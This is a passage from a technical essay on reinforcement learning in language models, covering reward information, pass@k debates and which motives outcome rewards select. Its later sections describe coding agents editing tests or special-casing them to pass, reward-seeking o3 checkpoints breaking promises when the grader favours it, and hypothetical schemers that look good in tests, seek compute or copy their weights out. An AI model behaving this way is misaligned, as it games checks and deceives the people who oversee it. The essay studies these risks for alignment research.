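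Information share counts every bit equally, however often it affects what a model does. The spelling of an obscure river's name may take dozens of bits and matter in one conversation in a million. A single bit could determine whether a coding agent that can't make a test pass admits it or edits the test, a choice that could come up every day. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A few flawed environments add almost nothing to reinforcement learning's share of either compute or information.

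### Ord's prediction about breadth

Ord cautions that the million-fold gap is between upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit from either kind of training. In practice, a model might even learn less from the method with the higher limit. Ord thinks that this, together with the possibility of partial credit and the unequal value of bits, could make the argument much weaker than it first seems.

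But reinforcement learning was clearly working by October 2025, when Ord was writing. He guesses that a shortage of information would limit the breadth of what a model learns. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program could beat any human at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining gave models broader abilities, since a model learning to predict text learned about fashion and Ming dynasty politics as well as the subjects its developers cared about. Ord predicts that, as reinforcement learning grows, gains on targeted benchmarks will be weaker evidence of abilities nobody targeted, and the public will discover fewer abilities that surprise the developers.

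Epoch AI found that progress on its index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This is some evidence against a general slowdown but hardly any against Ord's prediction, because developers train for the skills that benchmarks measure. Developers can also broaden a model's skills by adding tasks, and Lambert estimates that current training uses about a million environments. With so many, a model could become broadly capable even if each environment taught it something narrow. Testing the prediction would require measuring skills that none of the environments train.

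### Few bits, aimed at the task

In a July 2026 essay, Beren Millidge argues that reinforcement learning can work with so little information because the few bits in a reward all concern the task. In pretraining, corrections for words unrelated to the task act as noise and can drown out the few corrections that matter. Millidge explains uneven abilities much as Ord does, saying that rewards improve performance on the tasks they cover and do little for the rest.

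By a rough estimate from the R1-Zero numbers, pretraining could have stored about 250,000 bits for every bit of reward. The reward information could make up for that gap by being more targeted only if fewer than one in 250,000 of the stored bits were relevant to mathematics or code. That seems very unlikely, because the training text contained a great deal of both. If one in a thousand were relevant, pretraining would still have supplied 250 times as much relevant information as the rewards.

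Millidge offers some evidence that the objective makes the difference. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts usually does worse than a policy gradient, even though it puts a loss on every token and so should be far more efficient on a naive count. But the naive count is wrong here, because the model wrote those attempts itself and both methods learn only from which ones passed. The two methods should therefore perform about equally, and Xiong and colleagues found that they nearly did. The speed of reinforcement learning is also weaker evidence than it looks. Millidge points out that pretraining also produces sudden improvements when developers cut the learning rate near the end, without changing the objective.

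More of the explanation comes from another of Millidge's claims, that reinforcement learning succeeds only when the required change to the base model is a few bits. Thirty bits are enough to pick one book out of a billion, but only if the library already has the book. Similarly, a few well-aimed bits can produce a large gain if pretraining has already supplied most of what a task needs, but even well-aimed bits can't make up for a lack of that pretraining.

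A small number of bits can still require many attempts, because the number needed to find a success doubles with every bit of distance from certain success. A task with a pass rate of one in ten million is only 23 bits away, but a developer who used all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts on it would probably never see a success.

The limit also applies less strictly to a whole run than to a single step. Success on easier tasks can raise the pass rate on harder ones, which then become trainable. Go programs that started from random play improved enormously this way, though they needed a very large number of games. Beam's run had twenty times as many episodes as R1-Zero, which should also allow a larger total change. Millidge's account is more convincing as an explanation of why current models improve so quickly than as a fixed limit on how much rewards can improve them.

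### Measuring the change in behaviour

To find out how much reinforcement learning influenced a model, a developer can compare what the model does before and after. KL divergence makes this a number for each prompt x:

D(x) = E[ log₂ ( π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x) ) ]

where the average is over responses y from the trained model. The developer samples some responses, has both versions compute the probability of each one, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. For an agent, the probabilities of the tools' replies are the same under both versions and cancel out, so only the tokens the model wrote count.

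Suppose the coding agent that can't make a test pass edits the test half the time before training and 99 percent of the time afterwards. If nothing else about its responses changes, D is 0.92 bits. That is a large change in behavior on this prompt, and D is the same regardless of how many episodes or GPU-hours the training took.

If an agent used to begin half its replies with "Sure" and now begins 99 percent of them that way, the KL divergence is also 0.92 bits. KL divergence measures how much probabilities change, regardless of whether the change matters. Averaging over prompts can also hide the important cases. If only one prompt in a thousand involves a test the agent can't pass, the editing adds 0.0009 bits to the average.

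The result also depends on which model the samples come from. Suppose a model used to warn about a risk in 10 percent of its answers and now does so in 0.01 percent. Sampling from the trained model gives only 0.15 bits, because the missing warnings rarely appear in the sample. Sampling from the earlier model and reversing the ratio gives 0.86 bits. Both measurements are worth making, and response length is worth checking, since small differences at each token add up over a long response.

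The second measure is a direct count of how often each saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, passes the same set of tasks or edits a test. Both checkpoints need the same token budget, or the comparison will mix the effects of training with the benefit of thinking longer. The GPT-4o and o1 scores have this problem.

However, checkpoint comparisons can't divide the credit between stages. Suppose a model scores 20 percent after pretraining and 60 percent after reinforcement learning, while a randomly initialised model given the same rewards scores zero. Reinforcement learning added 40 of the 60 points, but without pretraining the model would have scored zero. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examines this dependence by pretraining a model with a billion parameters from scratch, saving checkpoints along the way, and comparing three kinds of post-training from each checkpoint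 on mathematics problems. This design can show how the benefit of rewards varies with the amount of pretraining, at least for one small model and one subject.

Counting behaviour also misses changes that nobody thought to count. Ranking prompts by their KL divergence, D, can help because it shows where the two versions differ most, and people can then read the responses to those prompts to see what changed.

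## Finding out whether training added an ability or made one likelier

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts before reinforcement learning and in 90 percent afterwards. Training has made a large difference, but the model could already solve the problem. If this is typical, a developer who searches the base model thoroughly can find out beforehand most of what the trained model will be able to do. If reinforcement learning adds abilities that the base model lacked, that search will miss them. (Whether it can add new motives is a separate question.)

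Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts, by writing the start of its answers for it, and by changing what it learned before reinforcement learning began.

### Giving the model many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Averaged over a benchmark, this is the share of problems the model can expect to solve within k attempts. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c successes and calculate

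pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain only failures. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups, of which 56 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. Putting the observed 20 percent into the simpler formula would give 49 percent, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

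Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Take a benchmark with only two problems, A and B:

| | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 58% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Training almost triples the score for a single attempt. But with ten attempts each, the earlier model scores higher, because it will probably solve A anyway and has a better chance at B.

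### The dispute of 2025

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily. On the 2024 AIME exam, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

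Their comparison also included a model that had learned from worked solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k stayed well above its base model's as k grew, so pass@k can detect an ability added by training.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They measured the average surprisal per token, or how improbable the tokens were under the base model, in 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two AIME problems. It was about as low as for the base model's own likelier solutions. Because this measure averages over all the tokens, it can miss a rare but decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a step that the base model would take one time in a million adds only 0.02 bits to the average.

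Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in May 2025 with *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained for much longer on a wide range of tasks, and reported that the model then solved some problems the base model failed at every number of attempts they tried. Yue and colleagues had left this possibility open. When they raised the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, though the base model still scored higher once k was large enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear in their own short runs on arithmetic puzzles, but they cite *ProRL* as a sign that continued training on hard problems may produce them. They call how this could happen perhaps the most important open question.

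Other apparent counterexamples are weak evidence because their comparisons cover too few attempts. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their base models, and suggests that they had acquired new patterns of reasoning. But its comparison ends at 16 attempts, and in the earlier study the curves often crossed only after many more.

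### Scores that rose on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues complicated the dispute in June 2025 with *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score, but the gains from random and wrong-answer rewards didn't carry over reliably to other model families.

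A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned the mathematics from it. The average update should also be zero, since a reward that doesn't depend on the attempt has the same average effect as a constant. Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to clipping in GRPO, which ignores updates that would change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. In practice, clipping favours tokens that are already likely. Qwen2.5-Math often worked problems out in code, which worked well for it, and training made it do so more often.

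Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, showed that the effect also depends on the prompts. Random rewards improved the same Qwen model when the prompts were 100 mathematics problems, but with 10,000 varied conversations its score barely changed on one mathematics benchmark and fell on another. With an OLMo 3 model, random rewards on 100 mathematics problems cut accuracy on school-level word problems from 86 to about 32 percent, while general knowledge and instruction following hardly declined.

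They explain this by saying that likely answers get more of the random rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because once the program subtracts the group average, likely answers also get more of the random penalties. Still, the experiments show that a rise in score can come from the model's existing tendencies, even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. A developer who wants to know what the model learned from the rewards should run the same training with random rewards and see how much of the gain remains.

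### Writing the start of the base model's answer

If training mainly changes how the model starts its answers, the base model should do as well as the trained one when it continues from the trained model's openings. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, using Olmo-3-7B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. One model wrote the opening of each answer, ending two tokens after the first blank line, and then either the same model or the other one continued. Each combination attempted every MATH-500 problem four times.

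| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |

When the base model continued the trained model's opening, it did as well as the trained model (the gap between 77.7 and 75.1 is within the margin of error). The trained model lost nearly all of its advantage when it continued the base model's opening. In 99 percent of the trained model's answers, the two tokens after the first blank line were "Okay" and a comma.

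The base model's accuracy can also be raised without using the trained model. Wang and colleagues searched for openings that made the base model's answers agree with one another, without using the correct answers. For Olmo, they found a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". (The prompt ended without a full stop, so the model often began by adding one.) When every answer began with this opening, accuracy rose from 42.2 to 77.9 percent. Longer answers don't explain the gain, because some other openings produced answers twice as long but lower accuracy than no fixed opening.

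Reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14 to 65 percent. If we count only whether an answer starts this way, the KL divergence is 0.99 bits. A change of about one bit per prompt can therefore produce most of the improvement on MATH-500, if it comes at the right place. Wang and colleagues got a similar improvement without rewards by editing a single weight matrix to make the opening likely. This may partly explain why Morris and colleagues achieved so much with 13 parameters, although they started from an instruction-tuned model, and fixed openings tend to help such models less.

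On harder problems the opening accounts for less of the gain. These are the scores for single attempts:

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with fixed opening | Trained model | Share of the gain from the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | all |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |

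The trained model also stayed ahead with 16 attempts, solving 68.6 percent of AIME 2024 compared with 56.6 percent for the base model with the fixed opening. This gap is uncertain because an AIME exam has only 30 problems, but it suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught Olmo something besides how to begin a response.

A pass@k comparison can easily mislead because a base model's score depends on how someone prompts it, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. In results for another model, Qwen3-14B, the base model solved 37.9 percent of AIME 2024 with 16 attempts, and the trained model solved 57.5 percent. With "Alright" and a comma fixed at the start, the base model solved 61.5 percent, more than the trained model.

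Sometimes the base model fails to give an answer that the grader can read. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics by reinforcement learning and found that its average on twelve tests of general reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8. Its score on one of them, MMLU-Pro, rose from 9.2 to 45.7 percent. Most MMLU-Pro questions offer ten choices, so blind guessing would score about 10 percent. Practising mathematics is unlikely to have taught the model enough to explain that rise, so it probably already knew many of the answers and learned to give them in the expected form. This test accounts for about 3 of the 10 points by which the average rose.

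Hou and colleagues also found that the broader gains didn't require reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but not in general reasoning. The difference disappeared when they fine-tuned on about 138,000 solutions, as many as the reinforcement learning run had sampled, even though 98,000 of them ended in wrong answers. They attribute this to the rarer solution methods in the larger set. The solutions came from stronger models, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have produced them.

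The experiments with opening words started reinforcement learning directly from base models, and Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B. Their training runs used only about 154,000 attempts each, while training for Reflection's Beam used more than 100 million episodes. Nobody has shown that a few opening words could reproduce the gains from a run of that size.

### Changing what the base model knew beforehand

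The openings work because of the data the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. In Olmo's mid-training data, 83 percent of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When answers had to start with "Chicken", the original model was right 2.4 percent of the time and the retrained model 37.2 percent, nearly the same as with "Okay".

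"Okay" still worked after the replacement, perhaps because the model had learned the association even earlier. So the researchers put "Okay" in front of ordinary questions in the training data. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2 percent. These experiments show that the model learned the link between the opening and the reasoning from its training data before reinforcement learning, which only had to make the opening more common.

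Clay and colleagues directly varied the starting probability of a behaviour. They rewarded four models for producing an exact film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They used two versions of each model, an unmodified one and a primed one that had first been fine-tuned on data that included the quotation.

| Model | Unmodified, before rewards | Unmodified, after | Primed, before rewards | Primed, after |
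|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |

The largest model learned nothing from the rewards when unmodified, but learned the quotation perfectly once primed. The model and the reward were the same in both cases, so the starting probability made the difference. A higher starting probability produces many more useful groups. With eight attempts per group, a quarter of groups contain at least one success at a pass rate of 3.52 percent, compared with only 4 percent of groups at a pass rate of 0.48 percent. Clay and colleagues also trained versions to avoid the quotation, and none recovered it from pass-or-fail rewards.

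Clay and colleagues then gave Qwen3-1.7B partial credit for how close its output was to the quotation, and it reached nearly 50 percent. On one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9 percent. Training with pass-or-fail rewards raised this to 10.2 percent, while training with a second language model that gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2 percent. They argue that this refutes the view that reinforcement learning can only select among what the base model already does.

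The AIME result doesn't show that training added an ability. At a pass rate of 3.9 percent, 128 attempts have a 99 percent chance of including a success, so by the pass@k test the model could already solve the problem. A version trained to avoid the right answer stayed at a pass rate of zero even with partial credit, although it learned to reach more of the intermediate results. The experiment shows that better feedback can make a rare ability more common when pass-or-fail rewards would not, but that feedback required a judge that had the steps of the solution.

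The arithmetic puzzles test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In some puzzles, the answer to one part is used in the next. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one model on ordinary puzzles and another on a mixture that included two-part puzzles, then trained both by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The model that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the parts separately.

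Yuan, Chen and colleagues found the opposite in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), where reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills in a synthetic task. The two results may differ because of how often the models already succeeded when reinforcement learning began. A model that never completes a three-part chain gets no useful rewards, even if it could learn from them. Starting the second puzzle model's reinforcement learning on two-part chains would have tested this explanation.

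### How small changes can add up to a new ability

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found a large gain that involved no new strategy. One of their models had learned from examples with two to five steps to solve for an unknown number by working backwards. On puzzles with six to nine steps, it was right 38.9 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning on these longer puzzles raised its accuracy to 96.0 percent, while reinforcement learning on the short ones lowered it to 25.6 percent.

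If mistakes at different steps are independent and a typical puzzle has 7.5 steps, the model went from getting 88 percent of steps right to 99.5 percent, which makes each correct step only about 1.13 times as likely. On a puzzle with 100 steps, the same change would raise the chance of success from about one in 300,000 to 58 percent. The experiment didn't include puzzles that long, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. But the arithmetic shows how training can make a long task practical for the first time without adding any step that the base model couldn't take.

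It also shows why the order of tasks matters. The original model would almost never have solved a 100-step puzzle, so it would have had to learn from shorter ones first, much as AlphaZero progressed from random moves to superhuman play. Each update only changes the probabilities of things the current model does, but after many updates that model may behave very differently from the base model.

A developer can arrange this deliberately with a curriculum, which presents tasks in order of difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for one on the grounds that ordinary training gets no signal from the problems that most need a new way of reasoning. It also proposes a criterion. If the trained model does better than the base model at k = 1 but not at large k, training has only shifted probability among things the base model could already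 do. If it solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts, training has added an ability.

Another kind of curriculum gives the model a hint or a partial solution when it fails. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) argues that the model then learns to continue from the hint but never has to produce the hint itself. If so, the new ability may depend on being given the first steps. A fair test of such training has to leave the hints out.

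### When success in many attempts proves little

A correct answer among many attempts may be a lucky guess. The answer to an AIME problem is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The arithmetic puzzles have only eleven possible answers, so at least one of 16 random guesses is right 78 percent of the time. The puzzle model that had learned only to work forwards scored 10.7 percent on the longer puzzles with an unknown starting number, close to the 9.1 percent expected from random guessing, so extra attempts there would mostly measure luck.

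Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The samples are small, but they suggest that luck alone didn't produce the base models' lead. The programming results support this, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

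With enough attempts, pass@k stops distinguishing between models. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can produce every possible text, including a correct proof of any theorem. As k grows, pass@k therefore approaches 100 percent on every solvable problem, even for a model that chooses tokens at random. Sampling settings can cause the opposite error. Yue and colleagues, like many others, excluded the least likely tokens at each point, which can make a rare solution impossible to sample.

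Whether the base model could already do a task therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. In the 100-step example, it would almost certainly fail in 1,000 attempts and would probably succeed in a million. The right number to allow depends on how someone could use the attempts. If a program can check the answers, a user can sample thousands and keep one that passes. Without such a check, one success in a thousand is nearly useless, because nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. An agent that sends a message or deletes a file often can't undo the action and try again. If training raised the success rate on such a task from 0.1 to 90 percent, pass@10,000 would be above 99.9 percent both before and after, but only the trained model would succeed often enough that it could be trusted with the task or be dangerous.

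## Predicting which motives outcome rewards favour

Two coding models that write the same programs earn the same rewards, even if one is trying to do what the user asked and the other is trying to make the tests pass. The reward depends on what the model did, so when two motives lead to the same scored behaviour, the mutual information between motive and reward is zero, no matter how many episodes the model is trained on.

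Training still produces some motive. When two motives earn the same reward, updates preserve or widen any lead one had at the start, as with 11 and 13 in the prime number example. The resulting motive therefore depends on the base model, how learned behaviour carries over to new situations, and any other training the developer does.

### Three motives that pass the same tests

Suppose a coding agent could end up with any of three motives and would be equally skilled with each. It might want to write the program the user asked for, or it might want to make the tests pass. Or it might want computing power for a project of its own after release, and expect the developer to release it only if it scores well.

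| Situation | Do what the user asked | Make the tests pass | Get computing power after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the tests are correct | Correct program, passes | Correct program, passes | Correct program, passes |
| One test expects a wrong answer | Correct program and a warning, fails | Special case for that test, passes | Special case for that test, passes |
| A test passes only if the program leaks passwords, and the developer is clearly watching | Refuses, fails | Leaks the passwords, passes | Refuses in order to be released, fails |
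| After release, with no tests | Correct program | Hard to predict | Looks for computing power to take |

If every training task is like the first row, the rewards can't favour any of the three motives. Faulty tests, as in the second row, always put the first motive at a disadvantage and leave the other two tied. If one task in a thousand has such a test, the first motive's pass rate is 0.1 points lower than the others'. Under the replicator equation, a rival that starts at 1 percent of attempts then needs about 4,600 units of time to reach half, compared with 15 for the procedure with a 30-point advantage in the earlier example.

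Only the tasks in the third row give the second and third motives different rewards, and developers have little reason to include such tasks in ordinary training. The difference between the two motives matters most in the fourth row, where there are no rewards.

Small agents have shown this problem for years. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. To look for regularities in such failures, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environment play a large part in what an agent goes on to pursue.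 *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine the solution it learns.

### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model is a framework from AI safety research for predicting an AI's motives when several would fit the rewards. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that affects the AI's actions. A pattern's influence is how much those actions would change without it. One could measure this as the KL divergence between the AI's action probabilities with the pattern active and with it disabled. The model's central claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

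A motivation is a cognitive pattern aimed at a particular result, which can be as small as closing every bracket in a program. A motivation need not involve feelings or a long-term plan.

To use the model, one first draws a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent, actions lead to passed tests and to approval from a second AI that grades the code. These lead to reward, which leads to influence after release, and that influence has consequences in the world. One then places a candidate motivation on the graph and asks whether an AI that pursued it competently would also increase its own influence. For example, an AI might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Training strengthens this motive if passing tests is the best way to get a high number. But if the AI can edit the file without changing the reward that the training program uses, the edit does not increase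 the motive's influence.

Three classes of motivation do as well as possible on this graph. Fitness-seekers, one of these classes, want selection itself or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. Their behaviour can differ. In the password test, an AI that wants reward leaks the passwords, while one that wants influence after release refuses because it expects the developer to train the habit away. The model's author thinks fitness-seekers would probably keep following local incentives after release, which would make them somewhat easier to control, though not safe.

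Schemers, such as the agent that wants computing power, seek a high score as a means to something that comes after selection. Nearly any long-term goal could make an agent a schemer, since power after release helps with nearly all such goals. The author therefore considers this class the most dangerous. But schemers may not be perfectly fit, because they might spend effort on other routes to their goal, such as copying their own weights out of the company, or mistake a staged opportunity for a real one and get caught.

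The model's last class is the kludge, a mixture of narrower motives that together produce high reward. The agent might want tests to pass when there are tests, want high ratings from a grading model when there is one, and follow fixed habits elsewhere. Its behaviour after release depends on the details of the mixture. A kludge has no motive suited to a new kind of task, so an agent that can work out what the grader rewards has an advantage there. However, a few narrow motives may be enough if a developer uses only a few kinds of reward.

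The motive to do what the developer intends belongs to none of the three classes unless the rewards match the developer's intentions exactly. It can still prevail if it was much more likely to begin with. Fitness in the model works like evidence in Bayesian reasoning, multiplying the starting odds to give the final odds. If the intended motive starts out 50 times as common as its rival and selection multiplies the rival's odds by 10, the intended motive is still five times as common.

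The starting odds of each motive are the least certain part of the prediction. Pretraining favours behaviour that resembles human writing, and developers can make the intended motive prominent by describing it in the training text. One general motive, such as reward-seeking, might take fewer parameters to store than hundreds of narrow ones, but narrow habits are quicker to carry out because the model doesn't have to reason from a distant goal each time. Many possible long-term goals would make an AI scheme, and some people conclude from this that schemers are likely. The objection to this counting argument is that training doesn't draw goals at random from a list, so the number of goals means little unless we know how readily a neural network learns each one.

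Developers also influence which motives survive by testing a model before release and changing the training if they dislike the results. This works against an AI that openly takes whatever reward is available, and it can favour the intended motive. But a capable schemer tries to look good in those tests, so careless testing may favour schemers.

The author later explained why motives matter even if they all produce the same behaviour in training. People often see a model cheat on tests and don't ask why. If the cause is a general desire for reward, a more capable model with the same motive might find drastic new ways to obtain it. If the cause is a set of habits suited to the training tasks, the model is less likely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. The author also wished the original account had put more emphasis on what it leaves out, above all the effect of an AI's own reflection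 on its motives, which might be the main cause of those motives. Ideas that spread between copies of an AI through shared memory could also shape its motives, much as culture shapes what people want.

### Why more varied tasks could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, turns part of this argument into equations. It sorts attempts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and those in which it just does the task. The average reward on one task is then

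J = p x + (1 − p) y

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, x is the average reward of such attempts and y is the average reward of the others. The essay calls x the reward-seeking skill and y the local skill. Each of the three quantities depends on one adjustable score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1. Following the plain gradient gives

dp/dt = a p²(1−p)² (x − y)

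dx/dt = b p x²(1−x)²

dy/dt = c (1−p) y²(1−y)²

The constants a, b and c set how fast each quantity can change. Reward-seeking becomes more common while it earns more reward than the alternative, and each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. These dynamics are the plain-gradient counterpart of the replicator equation, except that practice changes the fitness of both types.

Suppose a, b and c are all 1, reward-seeking attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, the others succeed 30 percent of the time, and 1 percent of attempts are reward-seeking. The local skill gets nearly all the practice. By the time its success rate reaches 60 percent, reward-seeking has grown only from 1.00 to 1.01 percent of attempts, and that share then declines. On a single task, reward-seeking wins only if its lead is large enough, if the local skill is slow to learn, or if its own skill improves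 unusually fast.

Now suppose there are N such tasks, and a habit of reasoning about reward learned on one carries over fully to the others, while local skills don't carry over at all. Every task then contributes to the growth of p, so dp/dt is N times as large, while y grows no faster than before. Reward-seeking takes over at roughly 125 tasks if it starts at 1 percent, and at roughly 1,200 if it starts at 0.1 percent. Similarly, in the essay's simulations, a habit that starts out rarer needs more varied tasks to take over, and the boundary is close to a straight line on log-log axes.

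Lambert estimates that current training may use about a million environments, far more than either number. But the example depends on the assumption that local skills carry over between tasks less fully than reward-seeking does. If they carried over just as fully, dy/dt would also be N times as large, and the extra tasks would give reward-seeking no advantage. Real skills such as debugging clearly carry over to some extent. A reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over very well and has nothing to do with reward.

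Nobody has tested the main assumptions on language models. The equations treat every attempt as either wholly reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all, add up the transfer from different tasks, and assume that getting better at one kind of attempt doesn't help with the other. The last assumption is the least plausible, since a model that gets better at programming should also get better at programming to please a grader. The equations also include no penalty for reward-seeking, although a model that already knows how to do a task may gain little from thinking about the grader first. The essay proposes fine-tuning small models to start with a known amount of reward-seeking, training them on one task and then on several, and checking whether more tasks reduce the starting amount needed.

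Researchers have begun to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to estimate which parts of training make a trait more common. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) take a similar approach using an equation from evolutionary biology. Both papers report that their formulas hold in actual training runs.

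### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish motives that look alike in training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on about 20 million tokens of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model motivated by its developer's wishes should do what the leadership prefers in both cases, while a reward-seeker should do what the grader rewards.

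They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, so its honesty seems to depend on what it thinks earns reward.

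A second experiment used matters of taste, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. As training progressed, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or the company's leadership across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, so training had not simply made the model more sensitive to anything it read. Højmark and colleagues also compared an ordinary open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The grader's preference shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 points and the other version's by 86.

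This is the best evidence so far that outcome rewards can increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't establish the underlying motive. By their definition, a reward-seeker may want approval for its own sake or use it to protect another goal, so the test can't distinguish most fitness-seekers from schemers. A kludge could also pass as a reward-seeker if one of its motives is "satisfy the grader when writing code". They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

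The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Differences between the models, or in the amount and variety of their training, could explain this, but one replication by a course participant isn't enough to tell which.

### Cheating that spreads, and reasoning about graders

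Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned to cheat for reward on coding tasks also became more misaligned on prompts unlike those in its training. The rewards contained no information about how to behave on those prompts, so the change must have come from how the model generalised.

A remedy called inoculation prompting supports that reading. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on the task. The model still cheats and earns the reward, but the cheating no longer goes against what anyone asked for, and the bad behaviour spreads less. The same rewards can produce different motives depending on the text that accompanies them. But models trained this way can still generalise badly.

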